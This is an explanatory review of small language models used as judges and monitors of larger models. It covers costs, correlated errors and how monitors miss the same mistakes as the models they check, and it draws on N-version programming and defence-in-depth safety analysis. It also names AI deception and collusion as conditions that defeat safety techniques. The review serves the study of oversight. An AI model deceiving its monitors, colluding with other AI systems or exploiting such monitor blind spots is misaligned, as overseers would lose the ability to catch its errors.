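# Small language models as judges and monitors of larger models, and the errors they share

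## What a small judge does, and why independence matters

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. Language models now produce far more output than people can read, so developers use other language models to read it. A *judge* is a language model that scores, ranks or marks the output of another model. A *monitor* is a judge that reads another model's actions, reasoning or answers while that model is in use and flags those that look wrong or harmful.

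A team that has trained a new model may want to know whether it has become better at school mathematics word problems. The model solves a few thousand of them, and a judge receives each solution with the question and a *reference answer*, the known correct answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) defines a judge this way, as a function from a question, a reference and a solution to a verdict, with a cap on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the judge may write. For the many tasks with no single right answer, the judge can work from a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares judges that have rubrics or references with judges that have neither.

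A monitor can check the answers of a company's document assistant. When an employee asks what notice period a contract sets, the assistant searches the company's files and places the passages it finds in the large model's input, a step known as *retrieval*. The large model then writes an answer. Before the answer appears, the monitor, a second model, compares it with the passages and flags any claim that does not follow from them. A claim that does follow is called a *supported claim*. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind built into a working assistant. It reads documents of up to 32,000 tokens and must finish within a time limit because the user is waiting for the answer.

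### Why the checker is often small

Here, a *small model* is either an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) with up to about 14 billion parameters, or a model from the cheaper tier of a vendor's range. The second group is defined by price rather than size, which vendors may not disclose.

The most obvious reason to use a small judge is that it costs less. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of a commercial judge as N(αB_in + βB), where N is the number of outputs to judge, B_in and B are the tokens the judge reads and writes for each output, and α and β are the prices per input and output token. They argue that above roughly ten thousand outputs, this cost becomes a bottleneck for training methods that use the judge's verdict as a reward. N is even larger for a monitor, because it reads every output.

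Prices differ widely even among cheap judges. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several of them make the same 5,003 judgments. One was Jev, a *decision model*, which is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Jev finished in 29 seconds for about six cents. Three language models from their vendors' cheaper tiers, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost 29, 325 and 66 times as much, respectively, and took between 14 minutes and 1¾ hours. These costs don't matter for a single test, but at these rates a service that gives a million answers a day and has each judged once would pay about $13 a day for Jev and about $4,100 for Gemini.

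A small open model also runs on a single graphics processor in the user's own building, so private text stays there and no vendor can quietly replace the judge with a new version. Laddha and colleagues list both advantages alongside cost and speed. The last reason to use a small judge is that it can be separate from the model it evaluates. Language models tend to favour their own output, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that many researchers therefore use a different model as the evaluator. A small model from another developer is the cheapest option, but it is harder to establish whether it is different enough.

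### What happens when both fail at once

A useful checker must be able to tell good output from bad on the evidence it has, however long that evidence is, and its failures must not coincide with those of the model it checks. A monitor that is right nine times in ten is of little use if the cases it misjudges are always the ones the large model gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues describe how a judge without a reference answer goes wrong. It relies on its own idea of the right answer, so when it and the model it is grading arrive at the same wrong answer, it marks that answer correct. A reference answer removes much of this danger, because the judge then only has to compare the model's answer with the reference.

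The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of items on which the large model errs, and q the share on which the monitor would let a wrong answer pass. The *phi coefficient*, φ, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here "the large model errs on this item" and "the monitor fails on this item". Writing out the definition of a correlation and solving it for the rate at which both fail gives

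joint failure rate = pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The product pq is the rate of joint failure we would expect if the errors were independent. The other term, the covariance, is the excess that comes from tending to fail on the same items.

Take p = q = 0.1. If the failures are independent, φ is zero and 1% of all answers are wrong and undetected. With φ = 0.4, the square root is 0.09, the excess is 0.036, and the undetected share rises to 4.6%. In a thousand answers, the large model makes a hundred errors in either case, but the judge misses 46 of them instead of 10. A φ of 0.4 is plausible, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 between nine judges from seven model families.

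The monitor's overall failure rate is 10% in both versions of the example, so a test on a general mix of items could not tell them apart. They differ only on the large model's own mistakes, of which the correlated monitor misses 46%. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes to measure this difference by dividing a checker's miss rate on the flaws of the model it checks by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. In the example, the ratio is 4.6 for the correlated monitor and would be 1 for an independent one.

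If φ stays the same, improving the monitor helps less than its lower error rate suggests. Suppose that q falls from 10% to 2% while φ stays at 0.4. The undetected share is then about 1.9%, the same as with an independent monitor that fails on 19% of items. This example is close to the worst case, because φ cannot exceed 0.43 when p is 10% and q is 2%. When the two error rates are far apart, the same φ can reflect a quite different degree of overlap between the errors.

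### Three sources of coincidence

Two models with nothing else in common will still fail together more often than they would by chance if the same items are hard for both. Ghanem explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee devised for software. Each item has one probability that the builder fails on it and another that the checker does. The joint failure rate is the product of the two averages plus the covariance between these probabilities across items. For example, if one item in five is hard, and each model fails on 40% of the hard items and 2.5% of the easy ones, each fails on 10% of items overall. If the models have no other connection, both fail on 3.25% of items, which gives a φ of 0.25.

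Shared origins add to this. Models learn from overlapping collections of public text, use similar architectures, and go through similar post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour with examples and rewards. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three closer links that sometimes exist: the same model fills two roles, one model descends from another (through further training of its weights or training on its output), or two models belong to one family. If the training data make an error likely in an answer, that error will also look normal to a checker trained on the same data. Ghanem adds that changing vendors helps less than it might seem to, because the post-training procedure differs but much of the public text stays the same.

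The two models can also share an error because they read the same input. If the document assistant's search returns last year's price list, the large model quotes the old price and the monitor marks the claim as fully supported. Both models have read the text correctly, so a stronger monitor or one from another developer would not help here. Somebody has to supply a different document. Ambiguous instructions can also cause shared errors, as can text that an attacker has planted in a source to mislead any model that reads it.

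A measured φ mixes the three sources, and few experiments separate them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Choosing a different model therefore seems to remove less than half of the correlation. Item difficulty seems to explain little of the rest, because when Kohli shuffled errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06. However, that test measured difficulty by disagreement among human annotators, and items that people find easy may still be hard for every language model.

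### Programs that were supposed to fail independently

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The argument for the method assumed that the versions fail independently. If each version fails on one input in a thousand, any two should then fail together on only one in a million.

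*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Every version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

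Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a line. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them, so hard items are the most likely explanation.

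Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed the work. Their conclusion covered only one small program. It implied that the method may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but not that it is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification asks for the smallest circle that contains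 them. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

Majority voting among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That average overstates the benefit, because more than half of all the failures came from a single bad program, which any two sound ones outvote. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419, because there a majority of the three shared the same fault.

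*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. Using different models therefore helps, but their failures are still far from independent.

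All of this concerns programs that solve the same problem, whereas a judge reads a solution that already exists. Ghanem is careful to call it a hypothesis that models which build, defend and test software will fail together.

### The same argument for layers of AI safety

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the idea to whole safety methods. Many AI developers now rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several protections, each of which should be enough alone. If ten protections each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is still 0.1, so the ten are no safer than one.

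Dung and Mai examine where real methods stand between these extremes by taking seven techniques for training or steering AI systems and asking which of seven adverse conditions would make each one fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, early deceptive behaviour, collusion between AI systems, and the possibility that checking an answer is no easier than producing it. Training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI model, and training a strong model on a weaker one's labels all require few resources to adopt, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. Other combinations look better. For example, debate between two models in front of a human judge and direct editing of a model's internal representations share only one clear weakness, which is that both could fail if a model generalises dangerously from training to new situations.

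Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. The arithmetic above supports the same conclusion, with the independent monitor at 19% and the correlated one at 2%. But Dung and Mai's table records their own judgments, which they call exploratory, and gives no failure rates from which to calculate φ. The table is also not entirely consistent with the accompanying text, since it marks iterated amplification as not subject to deception or collusion while the text allows that both may occur. The paper does not cover monitoring a model in use.

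### Measures

A judge's verdicts can be good in several ways, depending on whether it marks answers right or wrong or rates them on a scale.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the reference answer or the human label. On a scale with several levels, *exact accuracy* counts only verdicts on the same level. |
| Miss rate, recall | Miss rate is the share of bad outputs that a monitor lets pass; recall is the share that it flags. |
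| False alarm rate | Share of good outputs that a monitor flags. |
| Precision, F1 | Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact bad. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracy on good outputs and the accuracy on bad ones. |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | Pearson: how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman: the same for ranks, so that only the order counts. |
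| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible beyond chance. The quadratic-weighted version penalises a disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels. |

Plain accuracy can mislead when bad outputs are rare. If one answer in ten is wrong, a monitor that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

*Error correlation* is a general term for the tendency of two models to fail on the same items more often than they would if their failures were independent. The phi coefficient measures whether they err on the same items, regardless of which answers they give. Kim and colleagues use the rate of agreement when both are wrong, which is the share of questions missed by both models on which they give the same wrong answer. With four options, this rate would be one third if the models chose at random among the three wrong ones. The rate is important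 for a judge without a reference answer, because a judge that would give a different wrong answer may still reject the one it is judging.

Raw agreement is also flawed, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items by chance. *Error consistency* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing the difference by its maximum possible value. When two models have equal error rates, it equals φ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines it into CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability that each model assigns to every option.

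A panel of k judges with an average correlation of φ̄ carries as much information as k/(1 + (k−1)φ̄) independent judges, a number called its *effective votes*. At φ̄ = 0.4, nine judges have about two effective votes. The *preference leakage score* of Li and colleagues measures how much judges favour models trained on their own output. It uses two judges and two student models, each student trained on the output of a different judge. For each student, it calculates how far the win rate from the student's own judge exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a student's own judge gives it 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the excess is 10 points on an average of 50, or 20%. The score is the mean of the two students' figures.

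In a *cascade*, a cheap judge decides the cases it is sure of and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a cascade can be more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if the cheap judge correctly decides some cases that the expensive one would have got wrong.

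## Sixteen small models marking short answers

Judging is easiest when the answer is short and the judge is given the correct one. SLMJury measures how well small open models judge under these conditions. Laddha and colleagues had 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, from four families (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4), mark the same 64,824 solutions. Two models, the fairly strong Qwen2.5-32B and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, had written these solutions to the 32,412 questions in eight public test sets. Three sets contain mathematics problems, two contain school science questions, and three test general reasoning, for example by asking for the most plausible continuation of a story (HellaSwag) or for the person a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande).

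Each judge received the reference answer and instructions to compare only the final answers. The true verdicts came from a program that extracts and compares final answers. Thirteen judges marked everything twice, once with a cap of ten tokens, enough for a single word, and once with a cap of 8,192 tokens, enough to reason at length first. The other three always reason before deciding, so they ran only with the larger cap.

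### Results with the reference answer in hand

Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best. Its one-word verdicts were right 89.55% of the time, just ahead of Qwen3-14B at 89.51%. Size made little difference near the top, since Phi-4-mini reached 88.22% with 3.8 billion parameters. The weakest judge, Llama-3.2-1B, was right 43.15% of the time with one-word verdicts and 65.53% with reasoning.

A judge that marked every solution "correct" would score about 68%, based on the accuracy that Laddha and colleagues report for the two models that wrote the solutions. Llama-3.2-1B scores below that at both caps, and Qwen3-0.6B's one-word verdicts only match it. The table shows nine of the sixteen judges, and its last two columns give the rank correlations from two tests of open-ended scoring.

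| Judge | Parameters (billions) | One-word accuracy (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Summaries, against people | Conversations, against large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 | 89.55 | 87.17 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 89.51 | 87.93 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 | – | 88.24 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 88.22 | 87.61 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 87.56 | 87.81 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
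| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 86.79 | 83.70 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 77.45 | 86.62 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 67.92 | 76.37 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 43.15 | 65.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |

Mathematics was much easier to mark than general reasoning. Phi-4's one-word verdicts were right on 92 to 98% of the mathematics solutions but on only 79.5% of those for HellaSwag. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 97.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to 55.4% on HellaSwag. Laddha and colleagues suggest that Qwen 2.5 was trained heavily on mathematics, and that general questions need common sense that a model cannot draw on when it gives only a one-word verdict. The references also differed, with a full worked solution for the mathematics sets but only the right option for the others.

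On HellaSwag, with reasoning allowed, six judges from the Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7%. It's hard to see why models that only have to match one option against another would fail on a fifth of the items, or why they would all fail on the same share. A more likely explanation is that the program misclassified some of the solutions, so the answer key was wrong and the judges were right. Laddha and colleagues accept that the program can misclassify answers, though they expect this to be rare. They also report that 60 to 65% of the top three judges' errors in one-word verdicts were wrong answers marked correct, as you'd expect if the program sometimes counted right answers as wrong. People would have to check a sample of the disputed items to settle this. If the key is wrong, the best small judges match answers better than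 the 89.55% figure suggests, and this test can't show which of them is best.

### Short verdicts and long reasoning

Reasoning improved accuracy on some tasks and reduced it on others. Of the 13 judges tested both ways, 8 were more accurate on mathematics when they gave one-word verdicts, and 8 were more accurate on general reasoning when they gave longer ones. Among the stronger judges, Qwen3-4B gained the most from reasoning, rising from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 96.0% to 85.5% with reasoning on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school problems. Its new errors were mostly on solutions with partly sound steps and a wrong final answer. It followed the solution's argument and accepted the conclusion, although it was instructed to ignore the steps.

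Laddha and colleagues put the saving from one-word verdicts at almost 800-fold. That figure compares only the two output caps. It leaves out the processing of the question and solution, which is the same either way, so the real saving is smaller.

Long reasoning also made some judges easier to sway. Laddha and colleagues gave the judges one of six instructions about their role, such as "strict reviewer" or "lenient teacher". Qwen3-14B's accuracy when it answered in one word varied by only 0.08 points across the six. Llama-3.1-8B lost ten points under the lenient instruction because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible working. Phi-4-mini lost twelve points under the strict instruction, but only when it reasoned before answering.

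### Scores with no right answer

SLMJury also asked the judges for scores from 1 to 5 on two kinds of text that have no single right answer. It compared their scores for 1,600 summaries of news articles with ratings by human experts, and their scores for 80 two-turn conversations with scores from two much larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B.

Phi-4, the best marker of short answers, came ninth on the conversations, with a Spearman correlation of 0.22. Phi-4-Reasoning, which shares its base model but always reasons first, came top with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues conclude that marking against a reference and scoring overall quality draw on different abilities. However, the order changed only on the conversations, where the judges were compared with other models. On the summaries, where they were compared with people, Phi-4 still came first, and accuracy on short answers predicted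 agreement well (a correlation of 0.84 across the 16 judges). The conversation test is small, and one of its two reference models belongs to the Qwen line, which may have helped the Qwen judges. Even the best agreement with people was moderate (0.52), and Phi-4 did worse on fluency (0.42) than on coherence (0.62).

### Voting and debate

Laddha and colleagues also tested majority voting with all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, and needed three times as many verdicts. The worst scored 88.82%. They infer that the top judges share most of their mistakes, but they do not report the error correlation. Errors in the answer key would produce the same result, because every judge that marks such an item correctly is counted as wrong. The section on how much nine judges know together gives measured correlations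 between judges' votes.

Debate did worse than voting. Three judges gave separate verdicts, then read one another's arguments and revised their own for up to five rounds. Five of the seven debates that ran with the full token cap used three copies of one model at different levels of randomness, and each of those five ended 0.7 to 2.6 points below that model working alone. The best debate between different models reached 84.5% accuracy, against 87.8% for its strongest member. When three copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at the start, the copy that was right gave way to wrong arguments in 35 to 40% of cases. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives the debaters little to build on, and a confident mistake can persuade them as easily as a sound objection.

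### The same sizes without a reference answer

In all of SLMJury's short-answer tests, the judges were given the correct answer. The program that supplied the true verdicts could do the marking by itself, so the judges were largely reproducing its work. Small judges look much weaker when they aren't given the answer.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested Qwen 3 judges of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of human judgments in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The hardest set was LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of responses to an instruction. One response in each pair follows the instruction, and the other doesn't but often looks better. Qwen3-1.7B chose the right response 46.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 61.7% and the 32-billion-parameter version 67.8%. GLM-5.1, a larger model from another developer, scored 90.0%.

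Size mattered less on the other sets. Accuracy rose from 62.5% with the smallest Qwen judge to 68.8% with the largest on votes by users of the Chatbot Arena website, but it stayed at about 77% on PandaLM, a broad set of paired responses. It fell from 59.5% to 53.0% on a small set of technical answers with three quality levels. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only reliable gains between neighbouring sizes were from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

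Yang and colleagues also measured how easily irrelevant features change a verdict. When they swapped the order of the two responses, Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice in 32% of cases, and four releases of the stronger MiniMax M2 model did so in 12 to 15%. A measure of how far meaningless padding sways the judge fell from 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for the M2 models. More accurate judges showed less of both biases, but none was free of either. In a debate experiment that paired Qwen3-1.7B with a stronger model, accuracy rose by about 30 points between the opening round and the final decision. That result is hard to interpret because the software counted any unreadable opening verdict as a vote for the first response and did not record how often this happened.

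Safety judgments are harder still for small models. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 mostly older models on 534 items, most of which involved judging whether a response was harmful, illegal or otherwise unwanted. To pass the first round, smaller models had to reach an F1 of 0.85 and larger ones had to exceed 0.9. Only one model of up to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, passed. Qwen2.5-14B later agreed closely with the human labels, so size alone did not rule out a judge, but those labels came from a single annotator.

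The sharpest contrast with SLMJury comes from *aipsy-judge* by Keeman and Keeman (2026), who collected 3,000 AI replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Judges scored each reply from 0 to 5 on qualities such as how well it handled a crisis, and a score below a set threshold counted as a failure. The standard was the average score from three vendor models, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Seven open models then did the same job, and six of them were unusable. Three, including Llama-3.1-8B, often could not produce scores in the required format. The other three followed the format but rated nearly everything 4 or 5. Of the failures that the vendor models flagged, Qwen3-14B caught 2%, and Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 caught none, although all three are among SLMJury's five best judges.

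Keeman and Keeman argue that the cause is leniency rather than inability. Failures all score at the low end of the scale, so a judge that never uses the low end misses all of them, even if it is only slightly too generous on average. The one open model that did use the low end, Gemma-4-26B, is larger than the small models considered here, although it uses only about 4 billion parameters for each token. Keeman and Keeman trained it on vendor models' scores, giving the most weight on each quality to the model a psychologist trusted. After training, it caught 49% of failures, up from 22%, and detected 92% of crises. This supports their explanation, but the trained judge still missed about half of the failures, and the standard is based on one psychologist's ratings and the vendor models' scores.

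In their study, all three vendor models tended to mistake flattering warmth for empathy. For one reply to a user in immediate danger of self-harm, the psychologist gave 0 for empathy, while even the strictest of the three models gave 4. Averaging or reweighting the judges' scores cannot correct an error they all make in the same direction, and a small judge trained on the result learns the same error.

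### Rubrics that put the answer back

A small judge can do better if another model tells it what to look for. In *EVOLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a rubric for each question. A fixed Qwen3-1.7B judge scored responses against the rubric, and these scores served as the reward for training the same Qwen3-8B model to answer better. A rubric earned a high reward if it widened the gap between the judge's scores for a better and a worse response.

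They tested the judges on RewardBench 2, where most items set one good response against three worse ones, so guessing gives about 25%. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.2% with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B and 46.0% with trained rubrics. When they repeated the training with judges of other sizes, accuracy was 22.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 61.6% at 4 billion, 59.5% at 8 billion and 67.6% at 14 billion. Even with trained rubrics, larger judges were generally more accurate, though the 8-billion judge scored slightly lower than the 4-billion one.

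Training with a more accurate judge did not reliably produce a better model. The model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for the 4-billion judge and 69.0% for the 14-billion judge. A judge may be accurate enough to guide training, which combines many noisy scores, but still far too inaccurate to monitor single answers.

The trained rubrics helped largely because they were specific. For one geometry problem, the rubric gave the correct maximum area, 144, so the judge only had to look for that number. The share of criteria containing an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In effect, the 8-billion model had supplied a reference answer. This helps a weak judge, but it also means the judge can repeat the rubric writer's errors. In EvoLM, the rubric writer and the model under evaluation are the same network. If that network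 wrongly calculates the area as 140, it can write 140 into both the answer and the rubric, and the judge will approve it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for small judges often rests on the claim that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this claim for language models in general. To write a good answer, a model must plan it and keep a long chain of steps consistent. They argue that judging one only requires noticing an inconsistency or a factual error, which should take much less capacity.

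SLMJury seems to support this. Llama-3.1-8B solved only 49% of the competition problems in the MATH set, yet as a judge it gave the right verdict on 91% of the solutions to them. But the judge was given the reference answer, which removed the hardest part of the task. Without it, a judge has to find the error itself, and for a statement of fact that means knowing the fact. On a question with only two possible answers, checking is no easier than answering, because anyone who can tell whether "yes" is right also knows the answer.

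The results without a reference answer are less encouraging. Qwen3-1.7B scored below chance on LLMBar, and Phi-4 caught none of the safety failures. These results do not refute the claim, because neither study asked the same small model to do the tasks itself. They do show that a model can be good at comparing an answer with a given standard but bad at supplying that standard. EvoLM's rubrics improved the judge by having a larger model supply the standard, which required it to work out the answer first. The claim is therefore most likely to hold where the answer can be verified directly, as a factorisation can, or where the judge is given the evidence. This may include checking an answer against retrieved documents, if the judge can handle long inputs.

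### Judgments in the hidden states

Li, Zhang and colleagues have another reason to believe in small judges. They suspect small models can tell good answers from bad ones but fail to express this in writing. Each layer of a language model turns every token it reads into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, from which the model eventually computes its next word. If these numbers already separate good answers from bad ones, a simple classifier could read the judgment directly from them.

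To test this, they had Llama-3-8B answer questions from GSM8K, MATH and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as logic and factual accuracy. Four small models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then read the same answers with the same scoring instructions. For each answer, the researchers combined a layer's hidden states into one list of numbers, usually by averaging over the tokens. Without changing the small model, they then trained a *probe*, typically a logistic regression, to predict DeepSeek-V3's score from that list.

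The probes did far better than the written scores. For the logic of MATH solutions, Qwen3-1.7B's written scores reached an F1 of 15% on the five-point scale, and its probe reached 59%. On the two-way task of separating high scores (4 or 5) from low ones, the figures were 51% and 84%. Averaged over the five aspects on GSM8K and MATH, this model's two-way figures were about 52% for the written scores and about 80% for the probe.

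That comparison favours the probe, which learned from DeepSeek-V3's scores while the written judge had no examples. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the same scores helped little, which suggests that the hidden states hold something useful, but there was very little data to tune on. The test sets were also tiny. For logic on GSM8K, the balanced data came to 130 answers, a fifth of them for testing, so each answer moves the result by about four points. The target scores came from DeepSeek-V3, so a perfect probe would repeat that model's mistakes.

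The results on new data weaken the case for the probe further. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained it on one mathematics set and tested it on the other, its average on the two-way task fell from about 80% to 46%. That is below the written verdicts and about what a classifier would get by calling every answer low-quality, though they describe the two-way results as comparable with those on familiar data. The probe may have learned what low scores look like on one set of problems rather than a general sense of quality. It could still serve as a low-compute filter where the questions stay the same and a larger model can label a few hundred examples, but using it to monitor new kinds of request would need better evidence.

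### How many human labels a judge can save

Even an unreliable judge might be useful if people check part of its work. People label a random sample of answers, the judge marks a very large number, and a statistical correction uses the sample to remove the judge's bias from the overall score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

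Suppose a model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and we want to estimate this accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so without a judge we need 0.09/0.01² = 900 human labels.

A judge whose verdicts are also right 90% of the time is most useful if it flags every wrong answer along with an equal number of right ones. It then flags 20% of all answers, and the other 80% are certain to be right. Uncertainty remains only among the flagged answers, each of which is equally likely to be right or wrong and so has a variance of 0.25. The average variance across all answers is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and 500 labels are enough. If the model is more accurate and the judge matches its accuracy, the saving in labels gets closer to half but never exceeds it.

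Real judges' errors are less favorable than this. If the judge's errors are independent of the model's, it misses 10% of the wrong answers, and we need about 550 labels. If the errors have a φ of 0.4, as in the earlier example, the judge misses 46% of the wrong answers, and we need about 710. Dorner and colleagues found in their experiments that the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit allows.

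The limit applies to estimates of a model's average score, not to the value of catching a particular bad answer. It disappears when the judge is clearly more accurate than the model. In the example, a judge that flagged every wrong answer and wrongly flagged only 1% of all answers would cut the 900 labels to about 90. A small judge with a reference answer can be that accurate, but then somebody has already labelled every question. Without a reference answer, a small judge will usually be less accurate than the large model it marks, and people will still have to supply at least half of the labels.

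## Small models checking answers against retrieved documents

Small judges did well when they were given a reference answer and badly when they had to supply the standard themselves. Checking an answer against source documents falls somewhere between these two tasks. The documents contain the standard, but the judge has to find the relevant lines in what may be hundreds of pages and work out what they imply.

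Most work on this task treats the retrieved text as the only authority, an assumption that *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) makes explicit. A true claim counts as unsupported if the documents don't contain it, and a false claim counts as supported if they repeat it.

MiniCheck (2024), an early small model for the task, decides whether a document supports a given sentence. *ThinknCheck* (2026) is a later family of small checkers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Many other checkers are *encoders*, language models that read and classify text but don't generate it. Encoders are fast, but older ones can read only 512 tokens at a time, and many newer ones about 8,000. Liu and colleagues note in *Fast and Faithful* that contracts often run to between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, and regulatory filings can exceed 100,000.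 To handle longer documents, developers have tried enlarging the encoder's window, fetching a few passages for each claim, and splitting the document into pieces and merging the results.

### Reading the whole document

*Fast and Faithful* extends the checker's context window to 32,000 tokens. The checker receives the document, question and answer as one sequence, and marks each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Liu and colleagues first rescaled the numbers the encoder uses to represent each token's position, so that it could handle positions beyond its original range. They then trained it further on long texts. Such training usually hides some words for the model to predict, but nearby words are often enough to predict them, so the model stops using distant text. They therefore hid words in the second half of a text if those words also occurred in the first half, so that the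 model had to use the earlier text. They also penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for the model's existing abilities.

The model processes 24,000 tokens in about 63 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a user who is waiting. Liu and colleagues also attached extra classifiers to three of its 22 layers so that it can stop early. Stopping at layer 16 kept 97% of the full model's F1 and ran 1.4 times as fast, while stopping at layer 6 kept only half of the F1.

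They tested it first on RAGTruth, a public set of answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. Its longest document has only 2,632 tokens, so this test shows how much the larger window hurts performance on short texts. On whole answers, it scored slightly lower than LettuceDetect, an encoder with an 8,000-token window (an F1 of 77.0% compared with 79.2%). The gap was larger on single tokens (0.53 compared with 0.62).

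The researchers had to build their own test for long documents. They had a language model write answers about stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, then prompted a model to plant errors in half of the answers. A program labelled the errors. On the 337 test answers, whose inputs averaged about 17,500 tokens, the new checker had a recall of 0.55, compared with 0.06 for a model limited to 8,000 tokens.

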